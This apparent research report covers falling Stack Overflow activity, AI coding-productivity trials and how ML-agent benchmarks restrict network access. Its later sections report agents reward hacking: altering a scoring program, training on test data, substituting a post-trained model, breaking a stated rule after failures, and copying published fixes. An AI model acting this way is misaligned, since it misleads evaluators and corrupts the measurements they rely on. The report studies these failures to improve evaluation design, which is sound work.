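People have almost stopped posting on Stack Overflow, which is the clearest sign that AI assistants have replaced some online resources. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives counts from the site's public database.

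| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, so the counts depend on the date of the query. PPC Land gives 1,442 questions for July 2026, while Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), published in mid-August, gives 1,304. The two sources differ by only a few questions for earlier months, probably because most deletions happen soon after posting. Both July counts are less than 1% of the peak of about 207,000 questions in March 2014.

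The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, with a drop of 28% between 2020 and 2022. The site had long had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's policy on AI content also affected the count, so AI can't account for all of the later fall.

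Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, estimated the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. These were Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, posting fell further on Stack Overflow than on these sites, by an estimated 16% of weekly posts. This extra fall is probably due to ChatGPT if all the sites had followed similar trends before the release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an estimate of 25% within six months of the release.

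Those estimates cover only the first months, when ChatGPT could not search the web or read a project's files. Posting has since fallen by more than 90%. No comparison of this kind covers the whole period, and one would be hard to make now that capable assistants are available almost everywhere. But the timing and size of the fall make it very likely that AI caused most of it.

Questions that a model can answer from memory disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted between two years before ChatGPT's release and three years after. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before the release to about 7% at the end, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Easier questions declined mostly in subjects that already had many posts, such as loops and NumPy. Del Rio-Chanona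 and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT was a better substitute for asking questions online about programming languages with more training data.

The share of questions that were advanced grew about 3.6-fold, but the site received only a twelfth as many questions in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of advanced questions must have fallen by roughly 70%. Assistants have probably taken over many difficult questions as well as nearly all the easy ones.

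Han and colleagues use OpenAI's API as an example of a subject with little earlier data. Its share of tags rose from 0.008% before ChatGPT's release to 0.150% afterwards. This suggests that people still ask each other about software too new to be in a model's training data, although a product that suddenly gained millions of users would attract more questions anyway. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) found that discussion grew overall from 2021 to January 2025, but that participation had recently declined.

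The people who answer questions may be leaving too, though the evidence conflicts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites research that found the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced users stayed active. Huxiu describes a July 2026 working paper by Kenny Ching, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that highly rated users began leaving faster in 2022 and eventually left almost as quickly as others. The two findings may describe different stages of the decline.

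Developers still read Stack Overflow, though they post there less. The site has about 24 million questions, and more than 80% of respondents to the 2025 survey visited it at least several times a month. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company as arguing that its answers now reach many developers through AI tools, which is plausible given how much of the archive went into training data.

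The date of a sandbox's Stack Overflow snapshot matters less than it used to, because questions posted since the start of 2025 make up only about 0.5% of the archive. A snapshot from late 2024 contains nearly everything on the live site, but neither has much about software released since. Engineers now solve many new problems in private conversations with assistants, which leave no public page for other people or future models to learn from. Issue trackers and official documentation have therefore become more important public sources on recent software.

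### What developers do when they have AI

Posting data can't show whether assistants save time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude models from early 2025. Tasks took two hours on average.

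In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They could use search engines for every task, so the trial compared search alone with search plus AI and doesn't show how developers would manage without the web.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of usable recordings from 74 tasks. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time both on writing code and on searching for and reading information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the assistant (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up its output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more. So the assistant replaced some lookups, but developers also had to read and judge its output. They accepted fewer than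 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

AI slowed developers down more on tasks that needed few outside resources and on kinds of task they had often done before. Before starting a task, developers rated whether they could do it from memory or would need extensive documentation and searching. Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate because they collected these ratings for only part of the trial. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when code changes, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

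This suggests that assistants are most useful for the tasks that used to send developers to the web. But in the October 2026 survey, the most common use of AI in development was generating code in familiar areas, at 67%. Newer agents may be good enough to save time there too, or developers may still be misjudging where AI helps them.

The trial also shows that reading the code didn't replace unwritten knowledge, which developers often said the assistant lacked. One explained that the team knew what data the code would have to handle, and so knew to keep a particular line for the sake of older software, but that this was very hard to convey to the model.

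Other trials have found the opposite effect on speed. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on a complex task. Those with AI were about 21% faster, though the estimate was imprecise. The researchers set that task, whereas METR's participants worked on projects they had known for years and had less to look up.

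Both trials used tools that are now old. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, summarises a follow-up that METR published in February 2026. The effect among newly recruited developers was much smaller than in the original trial. METR warned that the choice of who took part could have distorted the results and called them "very weak evidence". Such trials increasingly face this problem because developers who depend on AI don't want to do half their tasks without it. The 19% figure is best treated as a measurement of how early-2025 tools affected experts working on their own code.

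Some checking has moved from the person who writes the code to the colleagues who review it. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were producing more, but review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than output. If the engineer in the leaf project lets an agent choose the colour scaling and doesn't check it, the choice goes unchecked unless a colleague looks it up during review.

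### AI use inside AI laboratories

The companies that build AI models employ many ML engineers and researchers, and use agents more heavily than most companies do. *Vibe Coding* describes an internal study at Anthropic in which staff reported large gains from AI and the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day rose. That number measures the volume of output, and a team can raise it by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

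Neither measure shows how the staff or their AI tools found the information they needed. An agent at a laboratory can probably use a large private codebase and records of earlier experiments, so it might do much worse on similar tasks in a closed sandbox.

### What remains unknown about ML engineers

The headline results of the 2026 survey don't separate ML engineers or data scientists from other developers. The April survey breaks down agent use by job title, but only for full-stack developers, academic researchers, senior executives, software architects and students. Among full-stack developers, 40% used agents daily, compared with 28% of academic researchers. ML engineers could resemble either group. METR recruited partly through ML forums and from projects tagged as AI or deep learning, but it didn't report separate results for ML work, and its 16 developers would be too few for a reliable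 split.

ML engineers may rely on AI assistants either more or less than other developers do. Python and NumPy are among the subjects on which models are most accurate without searching, so an assistant should handle much of an ML engineer's everyday code. But ML engineers also work with libraries and models that are only weeks old, for which the assistant has to search. They also have more reason to check its answers, because their mistakes take longer to show up. In interviews by Coban and colleagues, nine of 18 ML developers said they searched with language models, but the interviews are too old to settle the question.

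Nobody seems to have measured how ML engineers' lookups now divide between memory, web search and project files, or how often an agent's work stops because it can't download something. Surveys are a poor way to find out, since an engineer may not notice how many pages an agent consulted before changing a line of code. The agents' logs would be much better because they can record every search, page opened, and package or model downloaded. A few weeks of logs from engineers at ordinary companies would show which of these resources a sandbox most needs to provide.

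## What current sandboxes allow agents and human comparison groups to use

Without such logs, test designers have had to decide for themselves what to provide. Some sandboxes block internet access, some filter it, some leave it open, and others allow it only before the work begins.

An agent can reach the web through its sandbox's connection or through a search tool. The model usually runs on its maker's computers, and only the commands it issues run in the sandbox. Commands that fetch a web page or install a Python package, such as `pip install`, use the sandbox's connection. A search tool often runs elsewhere and passes its results to the model as text, so it may still work when that connection is cut. Designers who want to keep an agent off the web therefore have to remove the search tool as well as cut the connection.

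### Cutting off the network

Most sandboxes are containers, which isolate a set of programs from the rest of the computer they run on. Designers can start a container without a network connection, so that every download fails whatever the agent tries. They then don't have to predict which websites the agent might use or trust it to follow instructions.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the command line. It has 140 tasks in which an agent tries to invent a better ML method, such as a new way of measuring a model's errors during training. The agent has four tools, which edit the permitted parts of the code, run the test, undo an edit and submit a result. It has no web search and no command for installing a package or downloading a model. Instead, the designers supply the relevant code and complete implementations of at least three strong published methods.

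Lyu and colleagues disabled search so that agents would have to invent methods instead of relying on public solutions. When they turned it on in a separate experiment, scores generally rose only a little, and agents could easily gain as much from further rounds of trial and error. They conclude that the agents were limited by their ability to use knowledge rather than by their access to it. That may be true of this test, but the agents already had the code of the best published methods, which is much of what an engineer would search for. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the agent starts with only a dataset.

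### Checking each request against rules

A proxy is a program that sits between the sandbox and the internet and forwards or refuses each request. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. The researchers trained a language model to work in teams of agents, using 147 practice environments, some of them ML tasks. The environments are for training and are not a published test, but their designers had the same problem as test designers, because agents need some files from the network while other files would give away the answer. The researchers disabled the network where they could and used the proxy for tasks that needed downloads.

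The proxy checks each request against an ordered list of rules. Each rule allows or denies requests by host (the site), path (the part of the address after the site's name) and method (such as fetching a file or sending one). The task's own rules come first, followed by ready-made sets for common registries, including PyPI and the servers that hold Hugging Face's files. The proxy refuses any request that no rule allows.

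In the ML environments, the rules allow PyPI and model downloads but block datasets from Hugging Face. An agent working on the leaf project under these rules could install a library and download a pretrained image model, but not a collection of leaf photographs from Hugging Face. It also could not open a Stack Overflow page unless the designers had added a rule allowing it.

Web connections are encrypted, so a firewall that only monitors traffic can usually identify which site a program contacts but not which page or file it requests. Hugging Face lists models and datasets on the same site, so such a firewall would have to allow both or block both. The proxy used by Zarov and colleagues can allow one and block the other because it reads each request inside the encrypted connection.

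A ban on datasets keeps the agent from finding the test photographs together with their labels. It also keeps an honest agent from looking for more pictures of a disease that has only 40 examples, as an engineer would. But the ban doesn't cover models, and somebody may already have trained one on the same leaf dataset and published it. A rule based only on file type would let the agent download that model and submit its predictions.

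Package registries can leak answers too. In some of the environments, agents must repair a project written in Go. The public service that distributes Go packages also offers later versions of the project that already contain the repair, and copies under other owners' names. A general list of permitted sites would not have blocked these. Zarov and colleagues therefore deny access to the project and its copies first, then allow the rest of the registry.

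The proxy has to run outside the sandbox because the agents have administrator rights inside it and can change almost any file. When the proxy blocks a request, it immediately returns the reason, so the agent doesn't waste time waiting. It also has an audit mode, which records the requests that the rules would block but lets them through. Designers of other tests could use such a mode to learn which resources agents try to reach before deciding what to block.

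### Going online only to prepare

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of agents that develops a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. By default, its sandbox is online while it installs packages and fetches data, and goes offline before the experiment starts. Liu and colleagues cut off access so that the experiment's code can't download ready-made results or send results out. Users can instead choose full access, no access, or access only for installing packages.

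Zarov and colleagues also switch rules, but they do so before the agent's first command. Their environments can use broad access rules during setup and then change to the agent's stricter ones. The switch closes every connection that the setup opened, because the agent could otherwise keep using it. The agent itself never has the broad access, whereas AutoResearchClaw can download what its own experiment needs.

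Phased access suits orderly projects better than typical ones. About half of the dependency bugs that Huang and colleagues studied appeared only during development, when a phased sandbox would already be offline. AutoResearchClaw reduces this problem by repairing and rerunning failed experiments. Each experiment has its own container, so a new run can presumably download a different version of a package before going offline. The container also comes with more than 80 scientific packages and a few popular image datasets, so many experiments may not need to download anything.

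A system with an offline sandbox may still use the web. AutoResearchClaw, for example, searches the scientific literature outside the sandbox before it designs an experiment. This search can help it choose a method, but it happens too early to help with unexpected error messages.

The two teams also enforce their rules in different places. Liu and colleagues apply firewall rules inside the container, which Zarov and colleagues would consider unsafe for agents with administrator rights. AutoResearchClaw's experiments, however, run under an ordinary user account, which normally can't change a firewall.

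### Asking for more access

Rules written in advance can't cover every legitimate need, so *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) lets agents ask to use resources that its rules don't already allow. In each of its 20 biology tasks, an agent gets the raw data from a published study, instructions on which methods to use, and 24 hours to reproduce the study's results.

A gateway always permits package registries and other routine software sites, and agents may install what they like. For anything else, the agent submits a web address and a reason, and a language model decides whether to allow access. The model blocks resources that could reveal the answers, such as the original paper and its processed data, but allows software, documentation and general data such as reference genomes (standard DNA sequences for a species).

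In the leaf project, an agent with this tool could ask for the page that gives a model's colour scaling and would probably get it. It could also ask for extra leaf photographs, and the judge could check whether they came from the test's own source, whereas a fixed ban on datasets would block them wherever they came from.

The agent still has to know a page's address, because its five tools don't include a search engine. An engineer who searches for an error message usually doesn't know which page holds the answer. The judge can also make mistakes, and may decide the same request differently in two runs, so one agent gets a page that another doesn't. Designers can check for this if they keep a record of the requests and decisions, and they would need to check before comparing agents whose scores are close.

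### Leaving the network open

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives agents internet access. It uses eight AI research tasks to measure how well an agent designs experiments and interprets the results. The agent under test, the Researcher, can search the web and open pages but may not write experiment code. It describes each experiment to a second agent, the Coder, which is the same in every run. The Coder also has internet access and can install packages.

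Open access is less of a risk here because the designers wrote new tasks, required that no solutions to them exist online, and have kept them secret. The designers still rely on written rules. In an example task that they published but did not use in the test, the Researcher selects training text in nine languages. The hidden test text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection. The rules forbid training on text from outside the supplied pool or trying to reconstruct the test set. A language model checks each proposed experiment before the Coder sees it, and another examines every finished run for violations.

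Several well-known tests also rely on written rules. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, forbids agents to look at published solutions. PaperBench asks agents to replicate ML papers from scratch and lets them browse the web, but bars them from the original authors' code. PostTrainBench asks agents to improve a language model by training it further and lets them search freely, and some agents have cheated.

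Written rules can also restrict installation. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 848 small artificial tasks, modeled on MLE-bench competitions and generated to train agents. The instructions tell the agent to use only common libraries that are already installed. They don't give a reason or state whether the sandbox would block an installation. Speed may be one reason, since each run of the agent's code had to finish within 90 seconds during training.

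Zhou and colleagues then used the same instructions to test the agents on 22 real MLE-bench competitions. The designers of MLE-bench don't control such choices when other teams run the test, so two teams can report scores for the same model even if only one let it install packages. A reader who sees only the scores would attribute the difference to skill.

### The settings side by side

The table gives the settings of six systems. In TasteVal, the Coder decides on installation and downloads. The entry for Avalon-M1 covers only its ML environments.

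| System | Web pages | Packages | Pretrained models | What the designers supply | Stated reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS-Bench | No web search | Fixed versions, no install command | No download command | Task description, relevant code, code of strong published methods | To prevent reliance on public solutions |
| Synthetic sandbox of Zhou and colleagues | Unstated | Installation forbidden by a written rule | Unstated | Task description, data, sample of the required output | None |
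| AutoResearchClaw | Online only before the experiment | Before the experiment | Before the experiment | Over 80 packages, a few image datasets | To prevent downloading ready-made results or sending results out |
| Avalon-M1 | Proxy refuses sites that no rule allows | PyPI allowed | Allowed, but not datasets from the hub | Varies by environment | An open network leaks solutions, and a blocked one limits what agents can do |
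| BixBench3 | On request | Allowed | On request | Raw data, reference files, instructions on methods, common packages | To withhold the original paper and its results |
| TasteVal | Search and page access | Allowed | Allowed in the published example | Task instructions, training and validation data, common packages | To let the agent research papers, blogs and discussions |

The reasons given for these designs are mostly about keeping answers away from the agent. Only two of the six are justified by what the agent needs to do the work, which is how an engineer would look at the question. None of the descriptions mentions a frozen snapshot of documentation or forum posts, although an agent could use one to look up answers to many routine questions without network access. Agents in these sandboxes generally have either the live web or little beyond their memory and the files provided.

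### Why equal access can still favour one side

Many tests compare agents with people, and the result depends on what each side may use. Suppose an engineer and an agent each do the leaf project twice, once with the web and once without, and their models reach these accuracies:

| | Without the web | With the web |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 90% |
| Agent | 85% | 88% |

Whether the agent or the engineer wins depends on web access, even when both follow the same rule. The agent wins by 5 points if neither has the web, but the engineer wins by 2 if both do. Giving the web to only one side is clearly unfair. The engineer wins by 5 points if only the engineer has it, and the agent wins by 8 if only the agent does.

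These numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. A model can reproduce from memory much of what an engineer looks up, so losing the web lowers the engineer's score more (by 10 points here, against 3 for the agent). A comparison under restrictions matches the one at work only if the restrictions lower both scores by about the same amount. Blocking model downloads probably affects the two sides more equally than blocking documentation, since neither can reproduce a model's weights from memory.

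AI assistants also complicate the comparison between agents and people. People who are allowed to use them have an agent's help, but few engineers now work without them.

### RE-Bench and HCAST

METR's RE-Bench compares agents with 61 human experts on seven ML research tasks. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are long out of date, but the results show that time is also a resource, and that which group scores higher can depend on the time limit.

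The experts could use AI tools, which METR acknowledges may have raised their scores. Their scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what people could do with the AI assistants of the time, but probably too high for people working without them. For a company deciding whether an agent can replace an engineer, comparing the agent with people who use AI assistants is more useful, provided the assistants are current. Repeating the test with 2026 assistants might well change the experts' scores a great deal.

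Koch and colleagues note that HCAST, also from METR, has 189 tasks in software, ML engineering and cybersecurity, which took people up to eight hours each. METR collected 563 attempts by people with relevant skills, who it says worked under the same conditions as the agents. It apparently let these participants use the web but not AI assistants.

If so, HCAST's times are for unaided people, which matters because METR uses such times to express how long a task an agent can complete. If a task takes an engineer four hours alone and two with an assistant, an agent that completes it has done a four-hour task by METR's measure, but saves the engineer's employer only two hours. The ban does keep the human times comparable from year to year as assistants improve.

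### TasteVal's experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks, at least two for each task. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one graphics card and 120 hours in all. Both gave their instructions to the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model had written them. Differences in programming skill or knowledge of a particular library should therefore have had little effect on the result.

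The test measures how efficiently the Researcher uses computing time. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The method somewhat favours the experts, because it uses their best attempt on each task but averages several runs for the model.

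Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review. They knew only roughly what the problem would be. The models had no such period, but the experts' advantage was probably smaller than it seems, because a model has already learned from a great deal of the literature in training and can read more during the run without using up its computing time. A comparison without the reading period could therefore have favoured the models.

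The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though they all relied on an AI model to write the code. The restriction suits a test of judgement, because if an expert passed on a chatbot's suggestions, the test would measure the chatbot's judgement instead of the expert's. But the test doesn't show what a researcher with an AI adviser could do, which might be more than either could achieve alone.

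People and agents both had to work through the Coder, but this seems to have been less natural for people. A monitor rejected any description that was too vague for the Coder to carry out. In the best human attempts it rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing and the last ten, so people were evidently learning how to write for the Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that rejected proposals used no computing time, but they did take up the experts' time. Researchers who are used to exploring data by writing a few lines of code also had to describe every step instead.

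People also asked far more questions. Both the experts and the models could ask an AI model called the Liaison about the Coder's progress. Every expert did so, with a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of the models' runs included any questions, and the median among those was four. Removing the Liaison would have kept access equal but would probably have hurt the experts more than the models. Leaving colleagues out of a sandbox may also hurt people more than models.

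An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, most of it salary, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could do considerably better with the same budget as the experts. A comparison at equal cost might therefore favour the models more than one at equal computing time.

### Comparisons with published results

Some tests compare agents with existing human results instead of recruiting participants. MLE-bench awards medals according to how an agent would have placed in the original Kaggle competition. The competitors usually had weeks or months, and could search the web and read one another's advice on the site's forums. An agent typically has a day or less. A missed medal may reflect the shorter time or the lack of these resources as much as a lack of skill.

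In MLS-Bench, the agents and the human researchers each had advantages the other lacked. The best agent in the main experiment averaged 36.0 points, against 42.6 for the strongest published methods. The people who invented those methods could read what they liked, consult colleagues and run many experiments, whereas the agent had 20 actions and three test runs. But the agent started with finished code for methods that had taken their inventors a long time to develop. The 6.6-point gap shows that these agents didn't reliably improve on the best methods under the test's limits, but it can't show how they would compare with a researcher given the same starting code and three test runs.

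Comparisons can also go wrong when designers change the conditions for only one side. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by withholding the scoring method and the validation data, since real research problems seldom come with a measure of success. The experts had done only the original versions, with the scores available. Measured against them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12, slightly better than the experts, to 0.54, about half as efficient. The experts would probably have done worse without the scores too, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower limit.

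In almost every run of the harder versions, the models made their own test data. Opus 5.0 often built it from public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. An older model, Opus 4.5, mostly set aside part of its training data, and its own measurements often predicted the final score poorly. With only four tasks, neither model's drop was statistically significant. But the better approach, using public datasets, required downloads that the rules for Avalon-M1's ML environments would have blocked.

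## How open access leads to copied answers and unrepeatable results

An agent that can download public datasets can usually also download the answers to a public test. Agents in PostTrainBench have used their open internet connection both for legitimate lookups and for copying answers. Open access also makes results harder to repeat, because the web changes between tests.

### Ten hours, one graphics card and the internet

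*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well agents do post-training, the further training that turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a useful assistant that follows instructions. Each agent got one of four small base models, one of seven tests to improve it on, ten hours on a single graphics card, and unrestricted internet access, but no starter code or training data.

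Rank and colleagues include a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before training, the model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried first. The agent searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises that it knew by name, and wrote a filter to remove exercises matching the test problems. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and finished a second training run.

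The trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing. Gemma 3 handles images as well as text, so the software needed a file with settings for preparing images. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the file from the original model's page on Hugging Face. After another round of training, the model solved 37.3% of 150 problems.

An engineer would have done much the same. In a sandbox that allows only package registries, the agent would have had to write its own exercises and reconstruct the configuration file from memory.

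Across all the tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5% without post-training, and their makers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Newer models have since replaced these agents, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### How agents broke the rules

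In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the scoring program and another downloaded a model that was already post-trained. In response, Rank and colleagues added an automated judge and revised the instructions. The revised version forbade agents to train on test questions or answers, to change the scoring program, or to submit a model that they hadn't trained from the one provided.

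The judge, a second AI agent, reads the code from each run and decides whether the first agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If so, the run gets the score of the untrained base model. In one group of agents, the judge flagged the use of test data 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. In the one case of a substituted model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained version of its base model after its own attempts had produced unusable output.

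These are examples of reward hacking, which is raising the measured score in ways the task's designers did not intend. Some of them did not require the internet.

| What agents did | Where the material came from |
|---|---|
| Trained on a public copy of the test | A download |
| Trained on a public dataset that includes problems derived from the test | A download |
| Submitted a model that its makers had already post-trained | A download |
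| Put test questions into training examples they wrote themselves | A download, local files or the agent's memory |
| Wrote training examples aimed at the questions their model had got wrong | The scoring program's results |

Closing the network would prevent the downloads, but an agent could still misuse the scoring program or recall test questions from its training.

Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of one test has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it, and a careless engineer could easily have done the same.

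The penalty stops copied answers from raising the results when the judge detects them, but it probably deters few agents. It isn't in the agents' instructions. Even an agent that knew about it would lose nothing by copying once its honest attempts had failed, because the penalty is the same score an untrained model gets. The penalty also makes the results harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval 12 times and was flagged eight times. If each flag belongs to a different run, eight of the 12 scores in its average are penalties, and the average is a poor measure of how well it trains models honestly.

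Agents also lose track of rules during long runs. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. It did so anyway several hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), a later project on automated post-training, used broader rules that ban both original and altered test questions, including in the prompts that agents use to generate training data. This removes some loopholes, but a judge still has to decide when a new exercise is too similar to an old one.

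### What happened without the prohibitions

In a small experiment reported in *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents improve a model on HumanEval, using PostTrainBench's instructions with and without the four rules that forbid specific kinds of cheating, such as training on the test set. The agents cheated in four of the five runs without the rules and in none of the four runs with them. The cheating runs scored 70% to 99% within four hours, while the best run with the rules reached 68% after ten hours.

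The experiment is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because the sample is tiny and the runs differed in length and in the model being trained. Agents also sometimes cheat with the rules in place, as Opus 4.6's 12 flags show. But the result suggests that many agents take "get the highest score" literally unless told otherwise. An experienced engineer would know without being told that training on the test set makes the score worthless.

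Prasad and colleagues then built BaitBench, three prediction tasks with made-up data in which a shortcut raises the visible score but fails on hidden data. In one task, the training and test sets share sources. In the leaf project, this would be like having photographs of the same plants in both sets. A model could then do well by recognising the plant instead of the disease, and would fail on plants it had never seen.

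Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

These rates don't measure only deliberate cheating, because the judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that happens to exploit the flaw. Many standard methods will do that if the training data contains near-copies of the test data. To avoid it, an agent has to notice the overlap and accept a lower visible score. Still, six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the cases.

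Prohibitions worked better in other studies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade reward hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that in a test on security exercises, the strictest of several warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Written rules are therefore worth having, but their effect varies so much between tasks and models that designers can't assume they will work.

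Agents can take shortcuts even when the network is closed. BaitBench's shortcuts are in the data that the agent has to use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models in sandboxes without network access and found reward hacking in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In one case, the designers had left a file with the answers where the agent could read it. Simple measures, such as blocking access to such files, eliminated 88% of the reward hacking without making agents less successful at the tasks.

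### Software repairs with published fixes

Agents can look up answers most easily when a test consists of problems that somebody has already solved in public, as many software repair tests do. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how designers usually build these tests. They find a bug report and its fix in a public code repository, reset the code to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair it. Hidden tests then check the repair. The original fix remains on the web, and sometimes in the repository's history if the designers didn't remove it.

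In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, the code editor company. An AI auditor read the full records, or trajectories, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test of software repair and development. The auditor judged that in 57% of all attempts the agent had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost exactly, and that in 9% it had found the fix in the repository's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

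Even so, Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved many of these tasks by itself, since its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed both routes. It may look for the fix because that is quicker, or because it makes sense to check an answer when a published one is available. But we can't tell from its score in the open sandbox which problems it could solve without the published answer.

The audit has some limits. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor agreed with human readers, and notes that agents looked for answers more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. Cursor also has a commercial interest, because it sells its own coding model and promotes its private test. But that model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro of any in the study, so the results hardly make the company look good.

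Other audits have found much lower rates. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that agents retrieved a published solution in only 4.32% of coding trajectories. Differences in models, tasks, instructions and definitions could all contribute to the gap, so neither figure is a general rate of cheating. Both figures also come from changes to existing software, where each task has a known fix. The leaf project has no single correct answer, even if somebody has published good code or a trained model for the same photographs.

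Retrieval can also change which system appears to be better. *Ouroboros* (2026) compares two coding systems on SWE-bench Pro, both of which sometimes reached the published fix. When the paper excludes every task on which either system did so, the ranking reverses.

Open access also makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models became much better at programming in that time, but Jain found that newer Claude models also retrieve answers far more often than older ones, so part of the rise may reflect better searching.

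### Why the same test gives different results later

Suppose an evaluator runs the leaf task in an open sandbox in March, and the agent reaches 88% accuracy. Somebody then uploads a model trained on plant photographs to Hugging Face. In September, a newer agent finds that model and reaches 93%. The older agent might have done just as well with it, but the evaluator sees only the two scores and would probably credit the whole improvement to the newer agent.

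The web can also make a task harder. A site may remove a dataset, a search engine may rank a useful page lower, or a new version of a library may break code that used to work.

Once a test is published, people also discuss its tasks online, post solutions and copy its files. In the runs Jain examined, one agent found a copy of a test's web page that contained both the hidden checks and the correct fix. Agents tested later are more likely to find such pages, so scores can rise even if the agents' skill stays the same.

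The sandbox may also change. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a family of code-repair tests, have removed later history from their repositories, but Cursor had already copied the files. Two teams could therefore believe they are running the same test when only one team's copy has the fix in its repository history.

Sometimes parts of a sandbox come from different dates. In one task that Jain describes, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The version of jq installed in the sandbox was newer and no longer had the bug. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the answer.

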